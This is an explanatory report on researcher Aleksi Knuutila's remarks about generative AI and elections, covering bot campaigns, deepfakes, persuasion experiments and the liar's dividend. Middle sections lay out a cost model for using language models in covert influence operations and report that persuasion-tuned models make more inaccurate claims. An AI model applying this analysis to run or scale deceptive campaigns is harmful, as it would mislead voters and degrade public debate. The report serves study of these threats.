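# Aleksi Knuutila on generative AI, automated influence campaigns and political disinformation

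## Who Aleksi Knuutila is and what he says about generative AI

Aleksi Knuutila is a Finnish anthropologist and data scientist who studies online political communities, especially hate speech and misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive). He has worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Helsinki and the Finnish fact-checking organisation Faktabaari. He also uses generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) in his research, and in February 2024 he gave a short interview on how it may affect elections. He has said little else in public on that question, so this report relies on the interview more than its length would normally justify and draws much of the context from his earlier research.

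### Career and research

Knuutila took his doctorate in digital anthropology at University College London. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, he did long fieldwork for it with a monastic community in inner-city Austin, Texas, and studied how its shared way of life related to its political ideas. He has also advocated for open government. He used freedom of information requests to publish the first datasets on meetings between lobbyists and Finnish members of parliament, and he advised the Finnish government on its personal data strategy while at Open Knowledge Finland, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's profile of him.

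After his doctorate, the Finnish Cabinet Office commissioned Knuutila to build computational models for detecting hate speech on social media, and he used them to study the political groups that spread it. *Viha vallassa* (Knuutila, Kosonen et al., 2019), a report on hate speech against politicians and officials, drew on fourteen interviews, a large collection of Twitter messages and 1,393 survey answers from municipalities and parliament. A third of the municipal decision-makers said they had been targeted because of their work, and 28% of those targeted said they had become less willing to take part in decision-making. Knuutila told the newspaper Kansan Uutiset that hate speech can be impulsive, but that people also use it deliberately as political pressure, to silence a person or a point of view. The figures are self-reported and concern hostility from people, not machines. His work on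 online manipulation thus began with a kind that drives people out of public debate without anyone having to believe anything false.

At Oxford he was a postdoctoral researcher in the Computational Propaganda project, which studies organised and automated political manipulation online. *Latent space ethnography*, a 2022 conference paper by Pohjonen, de Seta and Knuutila, gives his affiliation as the University of Jyväskylä, and by 2024 he was at Helsinki. That year he was first author of Faktabaari's audit of YouTube recommendations during the Finnish presidential election, *"Katso seuraavaksi", puolueellista politiikkaa?* ("'Up next', partisan politics?") (Knuutila, Havula and colleagues, 2024).

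Two of his Oxford studies deal with public opinion. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) reanalyses the 2019 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup and the Lloyd's Register Foundation surveyed 154,195 people in 142 countries. Interviewers asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 40% expected mostly help and 30% mostly harm. The figures were 59% and 11% in East Asia, 38% and 43% in Europe, and 26% and 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The question grouped robots with decision-making software, and the last interviews took place in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. The results provide a baseline for general attitudes to AI but don't directly measure opinions about fake media.

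A 2022 study that Knuutila led, *Who is afraid of fake news?*, used a different question from the same poll. Among people who had used the internet in the previous 30 days, 58.5% worried about receiving false information, ranging from 32.2% in South Asia to 74.2% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The researchers then compared worry in each country with experts' ratings of how much false information governments and parties spread there, and found no statistically significant connection. This is modest evidence, because the ratings leave out falsehoods from other sources and the statistical model as a whole fitted the data weakly, but it suggests that public concern about misinformation is not a reliable measure of how much of it a country has.

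### Generative models as research tools

Knuutila has also used generative AI in his own research. In *Generative models for visualising abstract social processes*, Knuutila (2023) trained an image generator on photographs of London to find out what deprivation looks like at street level. He began with 538,148 Google Street View images from within 15 kilometres of Trafalgar Square, then used a simple classifier and manual checks to cut them down to 14,564 comparable views of buildings.

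The generator was StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, a second is trained to tell them apart from real photographs, and each improves against the other. The trained model turns any point in an abstract space of numbers, its "latent space", into a picture, and neighbouring points give similar pictures. Knuutila then found the point that came closest to reproducing each real photograph, and attached official statistics on income, education and health for the surrounding area. For each of the three measures, he fitted a boundary in the latent space between the points in the top fifth and those in the bottom fifth. Moving a point at right angles to that boundary makes the synthetic house look more like one in a better-off or a worse-off area.

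Since the three measures overlap, he also had to separate them. If **n**₁ is the direction for education and **n**₂ the direction for health, both of length one, the corrected direction for education is

**n**₁ − (**n**₁ᵀ**n**₂)**n**₂

which is what remains of **n**₁ after subtracting the part that points along **n**₂. In the synthetic images, better health went with larger front gardens, more attic windows and more trees along the street. Higher education went with Victorian facades and with hedges that screen the garden. Knuutila cautions that terraced houses dominate his sample and that the results are hard to validate. On a companion website, *This Inequality Does Not Exist*, visitors could change the houses with sliders.

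He later generalised the approach with two colleagues. In *Synthetic ethnography*, a blog post on their December 2024 article, De Seta, Pohjonen and Knuutila (2025) argue that social scientists can use generative models as tools for studying those same models. One of their three case studies is about deepfakes, studied through the first-hand experience of making synthetic media. Knuutila told the University of Helsinki's news page on the article that the aim was to let researchers go beyond observing AI from outside and "repurpose it and actively engage with it".

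His latest known work on generative AI is about using it to deal with information overload. For *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) interviewed twelve journalists, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine, and built a tool named TeleFlash. Every morning it collected the previous day's posts from more than 170 channels on the messaging service Telegram, filtered them by keyword and had one of OpenAI's GPT models summarise the rest, with links to the original posts. TeleFlash did not assess whether sources were credible, though one interviewee called telling reliable sources from misinformation "our biggest challenge". More than thirty journalists were invited to the pilot, eleven joined, and none of them filled in the feedback survey. In one report, the model treated one person mentioned in two posts as two people.

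Knuutila works with generative AI as well as criticizing it. None of this work measures how the technology affects voters.

### Bots, trolls and campaigns before generative AI

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it, and it may use true or false material. "Influence operation" is a narrower term than "online election interference", which *Charting the Landscape of Nefarious Uses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines as any manipulation of digital technology to influence an election's outcome. A bot is a social media account that software runs. A troll here means a person who posts under false identities for pay or on instruction.

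Before generative AI, influence campaigns divided the work between bots and human trolls. The organisers set up accounts in bulk with invented names and borrowed photographs. Bots followed one another, liked posts and reposted the same message until a topic looked popular to both human readers and the platform's software. They were poor at conversation, and their identical wording helped platforms to find them. Trolls wrote new posts, imitated local speech and argued with strangers, but each additional troll had to be paid and had to know the language.

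Traditional disinformation could still be large in scale. In slides for the Finnish parliament's defence committee, Jukka Niva (2025) of the Finnish broadcaster Yle gave the example of a campaign aimed at German elections. Some 50,000 fake accounts posted more than a million messages in German, about two every second, mainly claiming that Olaf Scholz's government was neglecting Germans to support Ukraine. The campaign is recent enough that its organisers could have used AI to write the messages, but they used the older method. Each account posted little more than twenty messages on average, so the campaign depended on the number of accounts and hardly at all on what any one of them posted.

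### The February 2024 interview

Knuutila's statement on elections is in *AI and elections*, a short article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) that the University of Helsinki also published. The article quotes five sentences from him, a little over a hundred words in total, and one of them is about how Facebook ranks posts, not generative AI. An unnamed writer wrote the rest, which may well summarise what Knuutila said but also adds examples and a survey of experts. The article links to a livestream from AI Monday Helsinki, an event on AI, but doesn't list Knuutila among the speakers. His remarks date from early 2024 and are about the tools of that time. His known publications since then deal with other matters, such as the TeleFlash paper and a study of how Finns discuss hate speech, described in Verde's *Study: How is hate speech discussed on Finnish social media?*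 (2025).

The heading of the article's opening section says that AI already plays a part in elections, and Knuutila agrees. He mentions bots, which are much older than generative AI, and adds that "the quality of AI-generated media is fueling the spread of misinformation". He discusses the fake audio that appeared days before Slovakia's 2023 election and says that such last-minute attacks "will probably only become more common". He is careful about the audio's effect, saying "We can't say how much impact this had in the end", but he does conclude that the platforms' rules and detection tools were inadequate. The article's writer goes slightly further and suggests that the audio "may have contributed to the election outcome". Knuutila's caution looks like the better judgement, given that Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the outsized effects many people had predicted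 for the 2024 elections did not happen.

The writer also lists uses of AI that need not deceive anyone. Argentine politicians and citizens filled the 2023 campaign with AI-made memes, the imprisoned Pakistani politician Imran Khan addressed supporters through an AI clone, and New York's mayor, Eric Adams, used AI for phone messages in several languages. These examples are not Knuutila's, but they help readers avoid misreading his position, since heavy use of AI in a campaign does not necessarily mean that the campaign is full of lies.

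The article's writer, not Knuutila, claims that "it is becoming cheaper to produce misinformation" as generative tools improve, and that the quality of fake video and audio has risen. Knuutila may agree, and the point is hardly controversial. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency also says in *AI and election interference* that individual users can now make in seconds what used to require advanced technology. But cheaper fakes don't necessarily make it cheaper to change votes, and Knuutila doesn't connect the two.

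Knuutila said that "media doesn't need to be realistic to be persuasive", because anyone can cut and edit a recording to change its meaning. Such a recording is a cheapfake, meaning genuine media that simple editing has made misleading. Examples include a slowed-down video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, and clips of Finnish politics in which someone had reordered the speech. A deepfake is realistic audio, imagery or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI.

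The idea that a crude edit persuades as well as a polished fake seems slightly at odds with his earlier comment that the quality of AI media is fuelling misinformation. Both could be true if better tools put more false material into circulation, and make it harder to detect, without making each item more convincing. This is an interpretation, as Knuutila did not explain how the two fit together and the interviewer did not ask.

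The writer is most confident in the article's section on doubt, which doesn't quote Knuutila. "Generalized doubt" is the legacy of AI-generated images and text, according to the section's heading. The writer says it seems certain that people will come to distrust authentic media and disagree more and more about what is real. Some politicians will find this useful, according to the writer, as the Argentine politician Carlos Melconian did in 2023 when he dismissed embarrassing recordings of himself as deepfakes. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, although the article doesn't use the term. Niva's slides contain a similar warning that images and video are losing their power as proof.

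The article conflates general distrust with the liar's dividend, but the two call for different evidence. Surveys can track general distrust over time because it is an attitude. The liar's dividend is a tactic that can succeed even when only a politician's own supporters are willing to doubt the recording. It would be wrong to hold Knuutila to the word "certain" on either point.

He speaks with more authority on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts a platform shows each user, because he draws on his own research. In 2017 Facebook began to give emoji reactions, which it had launched the year before, more weight than an ordinary "like" when ranking posts. Knuutila found that the rise of the nationalist Finns Party in Finland's 2019 parliamentary election coincided with a high proportion of "anger" reactions on Facebook, where the party's posts were also shared more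 than any other Finnish party's. "An algorithm that favors emotional reactions unintentionally promotes angry posts", he said, and it makes political campaigning angrier too. The Finnish figures show only an association, so it remains unclear whether angry posts won the party votes or a growing party simply had more angry followers.

The remedy in the article, again in the writer's words, is an algorithm that rewards engagement from diverse users and so promotes content that bridges groups. Specialists call this bridging-based ranking, and it favours posts approved of by people who usually disagree. Both the complaint and the remedy apply whether a person or a machine wrote the post. A ranking system that rewards anger will promote an angry message from a party's press office as readily as one from a language model.

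## Whether cheaper content makes influence campaigns more effective

Knuutila's remark that bots are nothing new complicates the interview writer's claim that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, because bots were already cheap. If cost had been the main obstacle to influence campaigns, bots should have done well before language models arrived, but in Finland they did badly.

### Bots and trolls in earlier campaigns

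Before the Finnish parliamentary election of April 2019, researchers at Aalto University collected more than 1.3 million tweets from 188,668 users. About 5.5% of the accounts tweeting about the election were bots, and they produced 2.5% of the election tweets, according to Aalto University's *Finns were reluctant to share election tweets of bots*. Only about one in 200 of ordinary users' retweets was of a bot's tweet, roughly a fifth of what the bots' share of tweets would suggest. In the municipal elections two years later, 11.7% of the bots' tweets got at least one retweet, compared with more than 35% in the American midterm elections of 2018, according to *Bots were not very active on Twitter during the Finnish municipal elections* (2021).

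Both studies cover only Twitter and may have missed some bots, partly because the detection software used in 2021 could not process Finnish. The bots may have failed because Finns had no interest in what they posted, or because the bots posted it clumsily. A language model can fix the clumsiness but not the lack of interest, and much of the disagreement about AI and influence campaigns is about which of the two matters more.

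Human trolls wrote better but had to be paid. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) collected journalists' findings on pay and quotas in Russian troll operations. Job advertisements from the best known of these, the Internet Research Agency, offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2014 and 2015. In 2022, another operation, Cyber Front Z, offered an undercover reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Its staff had to write 20 to 25 comments an hour, while the agency's earlier Twitter staff managed five or six tweets an hour. Across these ranges, a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91 to write, with an average of 44 cents.

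### Musser's cost model

Musser's question was whether a language model would save a propagandist money if a person still had to check what it wrote. Let w be the hourly wage and L the number of posts a person can write in an hour. A human-written post then costs w/L. With a model, the person reviews drafts instead, and gets through them α times as fast as they could write them. Each draft also costs a small amount c to generate. If only a share p of the drafts is good enough to use, the cost of each usable post is

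(w/(αL) + c) / p

The cost is divided by p because the operation also pays for the drafts it rejects. Using the model costs the same as using the human writer when p equals 1/α + cL/w. Since c is small, this is close to 1/α. If a person can review six drafts in the time it takes to write one post, about one draft in six has to be usable for the model to break even.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour, reviewing is six times as fast as writing, and generating a draft costs about 1 cent. A human-written post then costs 36.5 cents. A generated draft costs 7.1 cents, including 6.1 cents for review.

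| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with a human writer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 cents | 94% more |
| 25% | 28 cents | 22% less |
| 50% | 14 cents | 61% less |
| 75% | 9 cents | 74% less |

The break-even point in this example is just over 19%. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges and found an average break-even point of 25%, with 95% of results between 12% and 51%. For a campaign of ten million posts and a model that is right three times out of four, the average saving was about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The least certain input is the speed of reviewing. Nobody had timed trolls doing this, so Musser used figures from studies of programmers who use AI coding assistants.

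Musser's 2023 estimate used OpenAI's price for its best model at the time, GPT-4, which was $60 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). By July 2024 OpenAI was selling the output of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, for 60 cents per million. But most of the cost in the example is the reviewer's time, so even a free model would only bring the 9-cent post down to 8 cents. Dropping the reviewer would save much more, leaving a cost of about 1 cent per post at Musser's prices and far less at later ones. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still want a person to check the drafts. That assumption looks dated now that models have improved so much, at least for short posts.

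The model covers only the writing. Musser points out that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than filling it with text, and no language model gets an account past a platform's checks. The saving may also matter little to a government. At 44 cents each, the million German messages in Niva's example would have cost $440,000 to write by hand. A state could afford that, but a small party or a group of activists might well not.

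### More campaigns, or the same scarce attention

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, expected the first change to come from cheaper content. They argued that cheap text would bring in people who could not previously afford a campaign, favour firms that run campaigns for hire, and allow existing campaigns to grow. They also expected the content to get better, since a model does not make the mistakes of a troll working in a foreign language, and to become harder to detect, since a model can word the same message differently every time.

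They also predicted long personal conversations, which bots and trolls could never offer on a large scale. No organisation can pay trolls to argue patiently with every undecided voter, but a chatbot could do it. This is the most important part of their case, because it doesn't depend on large numbers of posts that people scroll past.

Early evidence shows that machine-written text can pass for human work. A medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from citizens' comments. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, a later model. On some topics the legislators answered both kinds equally often, and on others they answered GPT-3's emails only slightly less often. Neither experiment shows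 that the text changed anyone's mind.

Simon and Altay dispute this argument because a false story has to reach people and persuade them, and cheaper production helps with neither. They describe attention as the main bottleneck. Voters get more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few sources they already know. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it, and the internet already holds more of it than they can use. On this view, the Finnish bots failed for lack of demand and would have failed even with better Finnish.

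Persuasion is the other obstacle. Simon and Altay cite a field experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite a review of 40 field experiments on American campaigning, which estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. If professionals with large budgets achieve so little, an anonymous account that posts more often is unlikely to do better.

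Their argument is strong for posts and advertisements but weaker for conversations with chatbots. They accept that chatbots change people's opinions in experiments, but reply that chatbots are not necessarily better than the best existing messages and that getting people to talk to one is expensive. For the second point they draw on *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which counts the cost of reaching voters as well as the cost of convincing them. Newer results have weakened the first point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though the cost of reaching people remains.

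### What the persuasion experiments measured

The largest experiments on the question support parts of both views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the average conversation moved them 9.4 points compared with a control group.

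Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking with a model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. That is far more than political advertising achieves in the field. Part of the reason must be that the researchers paid people to read the message, while a real campaign has to win their attention.

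With extra training for persuasion, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024. This supports Goldstein and colleagues' prediction that more groups will be able to run capable campaigns. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to their concern about propaganda tailored to each voter. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts or apparent facts. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to do this cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

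In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test a model was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

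A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held them to human speed and length, the models no longer outperformed debaters who had since received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Cheap text therefore does seem to make persuasion more effective in conversation, in large part because it increases the quantity of argument. This is the best evidence for Goldstein and colleagues' side.

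When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A difference of 1.9 points could matter in a close election if it applied to everyone, but the typical conversation took 14 minutes and the participants were earning about £12 an hour, conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues say are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

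The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the results are also relevant to covert campaigns in which chatbots pose as people. But such campaigns lack strangers who are willing to argue for 15 minutes.

### Campaigns found in the wild

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that imitates news organisations, shows how AI can increase output. The research groups Check First and Reset Tech counted 230 pieces of its content between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 in a later eight-month period ending in spring 2025. That is almost four times as many per month, and the groups linked the growth to easily available AI tools. The growth supports the prediction that campaigns would become larger, but the counts do not show how many people believed the content. The operators also get around the shortage of attention with an unusual tactic, emailing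 fact-checkers and journalists to ask them to investigate the campaign's own fakes. The people who debunk a story then also help to spread it.

A case from August 2026 better illustrates Simon and Altay's argument. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very probably run from Russia, that wrote social media posts to promote the International Burke Institute. The institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel and publishes an index of national sovereignty that flatters Russia. Typical posts got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though it is unclear how many of those followers were real or paid attention. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of the third category on a six-category scale of how far such operations spread.

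The campaign made little use of AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, one of the listed experts, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*) that she had no connection with the institute. The institute denies that it is a fake think tank, and OpenAI says it cannot determine how the operators in Russia relate to the people who have represented the institute in Israel. The website needed credibility, and whoever built it got that by using the names and work of real academics, which is even less work than generating articles with AI.

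An earlier operation of Russian origin used AI more heavily, including for short videos, but was no more successful. OpenAI (2025) found that the operation's main X account for African audiences had 172 followers.

These cases are biased in the sceptics' favour because they include only campaigns that somebody caught. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so it has no record of a propagandist who uses a downloaded model. In a companion article for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Musser estimates that monitoring by AI companies could wipe out the savings from using their models if it caught about one output in ten, but adds that this would be extremely hard to achieve. Some campaigns have surely gone unnoticed, but it is harder to believe that many of those reached a mass audience, since a large audience includes journalists, researchers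 and political opponents.

### Where Knuutila's position falls

Knuutila's quoted remarks fit this evidence fairly well, partly because he claims so little. He is close to Goldstein and colleagues on supply, since he expects last-minute attacks to become more common and thinks better AI media is already helping misinformation spread. He is closer to Simon and Altay on effects, but he calls the impact of the Slovak audio unknown rather than small. He does not discuss persuasive chatbots, for which the evidence has changed most since he spoke.

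Knuutila's earlier work on hate speech suggests that cheap text could also be used to threaten public officials, which the persuasion experiments do not cover. A threat has to reach only its target, and officials generally have to read their mail, as American legislators did when they answered messages written by GPT-3. Simon and Altay's bottleneck therefore hardly applies. If abuse does push officials out of decision-making, as Knuutila's 2019 survey suggests, the lower cost per message may do more harm here than anywhere else. However, none of these studies measured whether language models have increased such abuse, and Knuutila did not raise the possibility in the interview.

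## Convincing fakes, simple edits and doubt about real recordings

The persuasion experiments used text, but the deceptive media mentioned in Knuutila's interview are all recordings. People tend to treat a recording as evidence that something happened. AI can therefore do harm both by making a false recording believable and by giving people a reason to reject a true one.

### The Slovak recording

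On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an AI-generated recording of a conversation that never took place began to spread online. In just over two minutes of audio, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to be planning to rig the vote. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), the fake conversation covered buying Romani votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. The audio played over a still picture of the two, with subtitles because the sound was so poor.

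Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the deepfake spread. Shortly after noon, Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account whose owner remains unknown. About 13,000 users saw it there. At around 3 p.m., Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it spread much more widely. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45 p.m. and published their verdict shortly before 10 p.m. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 from one Instagram post.

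The Slovak media regulator asked the platforms to block or label the recording. TikTok acted that afternoon, and Meta began blocking posts by late evening. Facebook marked Marček's posts as false, but the recording was still on his profile in November and remained available on Telegram. Slovakia bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, so the police could only warn about fake recordings in general.

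Knuutila concluded that the platforms' policies and detection tools were inadequate, and he was right about both. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only video, so it didn't apply to an audio fake, according to a Wired report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. AFP's fact-checker knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-made audio, and had to rely on outside experts and on odd intonation in the voices. But detection may have been a smaller problem than the delay in adding fact-checks to the posts. Both Šimečka and Tódová's newspaper denounced the recording immediately, and Tódová thought it too silly for anyone to believe.

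Better rules have not solved that problem. In early 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to extend its policy to audio. Meta was labelling some audio by the time a similar clip appeared in Iraqi Kurdistan, in which two politicians seemed to discuss rigging a parliamentary election less than two weeks away. One post of the clip got about 200,000 views. Meta closed two users' reports of the post without review, although it labelled other posts with the same audio, according to the Oversight Board's *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*. In its full decision, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, the Board calls Meta's enforcement inconsistent.

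Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, and some newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. Nobody can tell, because that would require knowing who heard the recording and how they would have voted otherwise. View counts don't show either, and some of the sharing took place in closed groups and chain emails that researchers can't see.

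The main reason to suspect a late swing was that exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that Fico's supporters were often unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the lead may never have existed. They add that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and that more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. A public this distrustful is more likely to believe the recording, but many who believed it were probably never going to vote for Šimečka. De Nadal and Jančárik still take the fake seriously, stressing that well-known politicians spread it and that studies finding that people consume little misinformation rarely cover countries with so little trust in the news.

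The case for an effect is weaker, and Knuutila's "We can't say" is still the right answer. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues that the recording mobilised disenchanted voters but calls the analysis speculative. The Dial said above its article that the fake "swung" the election, but acknowledged further down that nobody can gauge its influence.

### Slowed, looped and re-cut footage

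The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi was made without AI, and people viewed and shared it more than 2.5 million times on Facebook, according to *The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures* (2020). Facebook refused to remove it because it had no policy against false information as such. There is no way to check who saw or believed the re-cut Finnish clips, because the FCAI article names no politician, date or clip.

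The Pelosi video was convincing because almost everything in it was real, including her face and her words, so strictly speaking it doesn't show that unrealistic media can persuade. Knuutila's remark makes more sense if "realistic" means technically sophisticated. The Oversight Board took much the same view in a case about a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, at her direction. Someone had looped the moment of contact to make it look like groping. Meta left the clip up, partly because nobody had used AI to make it. The Board accepted that this followed Meta's rules but called the rules incoherent, because edits made without AI are common and not necessarily less misleading.

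Fact-checkers' experience in 2024 also supports him. *Näin ymmärrät tekoälyllä tuotettuja ja digitaalisesti muokattuja sisältöjä* is a Finnish-language guide that the European Fact-Checking Standards Network published around that year's European elections. It says AI-generated material made up a small part of the claims the network's members investigated, and digitally edited material was more common. The guide gives no percentages, though, and its "edited" category includes edits made with AI tools, so some deepfakes may count as edits. Most of the fact-checkers expected both kinds of material to become more important.

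Newer AI tools have added to simple edits but haven't replaced them. After the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte's extradition to the Netherlands in March 2025, a Facebook user shared footage of a Serbian protest with new captions and chants of his name, so that it looked like a Dutch rally in his support. About 100,000 people saw it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

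Some evidence also supports a more literal reading of Knuutila's remark, that a fake can influence people who don't believe it. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that a deepfake still influenced participants who accepted a warning and knew the video was fake. In research described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe such videos but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, which would be too late if the video appeared two days before a vote.

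Some propagandists don't seem to be trying to pass their images off as real. During Kenya's 2024 protests, an influence operation posted AI images of young demonstrators carrying Russian flags. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* concludes that the images, which worked more like political cartoons, were probably not meant to look real.

### The "Polexit" videos

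AI can also invent a speaker, which cutting real footage cannot do. In December 2025 a TikTok account called Prawilne Polki (roughly "righteous Polish women") posted AI-generated videos of young women who did not exist, wearing patriotic T-shirts and calling for "Polexit", Poland's departure from the EU. The account targeted people aged 15 to 25, and a web developer calculated that it got 200,000 impressions and nearly 20,000 likes in two weeks, according to Galka Reczko (2025), in *AI-generated videos showing young and attractive women promote Poland's EU exit*.

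These were not deepfakes in the strict sense, because they didn't imitate any real person. They misled people about who held the opinions being expressed. The lines that Galka Reczko quotes are mostly opinions, such as a wish for freedom of choice even at a higher price, and a fact-checker can't rate a wish as false.

The videos weren't very good either. Aleksandra Wójtowicz of the Polish Institute of International Affairs noticed blurred expressions and unnatural phrasing, but her research interviews suggest that some viewers don't notice such flaws. This evidence supports Knuutila's view of realism better than the Pelosi video does.

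The Polish government said there was "no doubt" the campaign was Russian, because some of the speech contained Russian syntax, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2025). Wójtowicz said it was unclear who was behind it. The syntax is a reasonable clue but not proof. The account had posted unrelated videos in English until 13 December, when it changed its name and subject but kept its followers. TikTok removed it after complaints, and the government asked the European Commission to open proceedings against the company.

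There is no sign that the videos changed public opinion. In a survey from early December, before the account changed its name, 25% of Poles supported leaving the EU, and 24.7% did in a poll dated 22 December. Different organisations ran the two surveys, and neither could have detected a small shift among teenagers, but the account clearly did not create the support it appealed to.

### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

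The liar's dividend can work without a fake, as long as the public knows that fakes exist. Carlos Melconian is a weak example because the article contains no evidence that the recordings of him were genuine, and if they were fake, he was telling the truth when he called them deepfakes. The article also contains no evidence that this claim kept him out of trouble.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal, though in two of the experiments some watched it on video instead. Each scandal involved an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as fake. One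 version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The table shows the change in support, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

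| The politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | not significant | not significant |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 | not significant | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who were given the text stories said they would not support the politician. That share fell to between 32% and 34% when the politician falsely claimed the story was fake, which is a large drop for one false statement. But politicians could deny written reports long before deepfakes existed, and the tactic failed in three out of four cases when the evidence was on video.

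In another experiment, claiming fakery won a politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but its lead over a plain denial was not statistically significant. Blaming deepfakes may therefore be little more effective than ordinary lying. In a further test, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support.

These results are reassuring, but the last experiments took place in November 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI video. The excuse worked against video only once, in that last round, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021. Growing awareness may have made the excuse more plausible, but the midterm elections had just taken place, and partisan feeling may explain the result equally well. The researchers did not test audio-only recordings, the kind at issue in Melconian's case.

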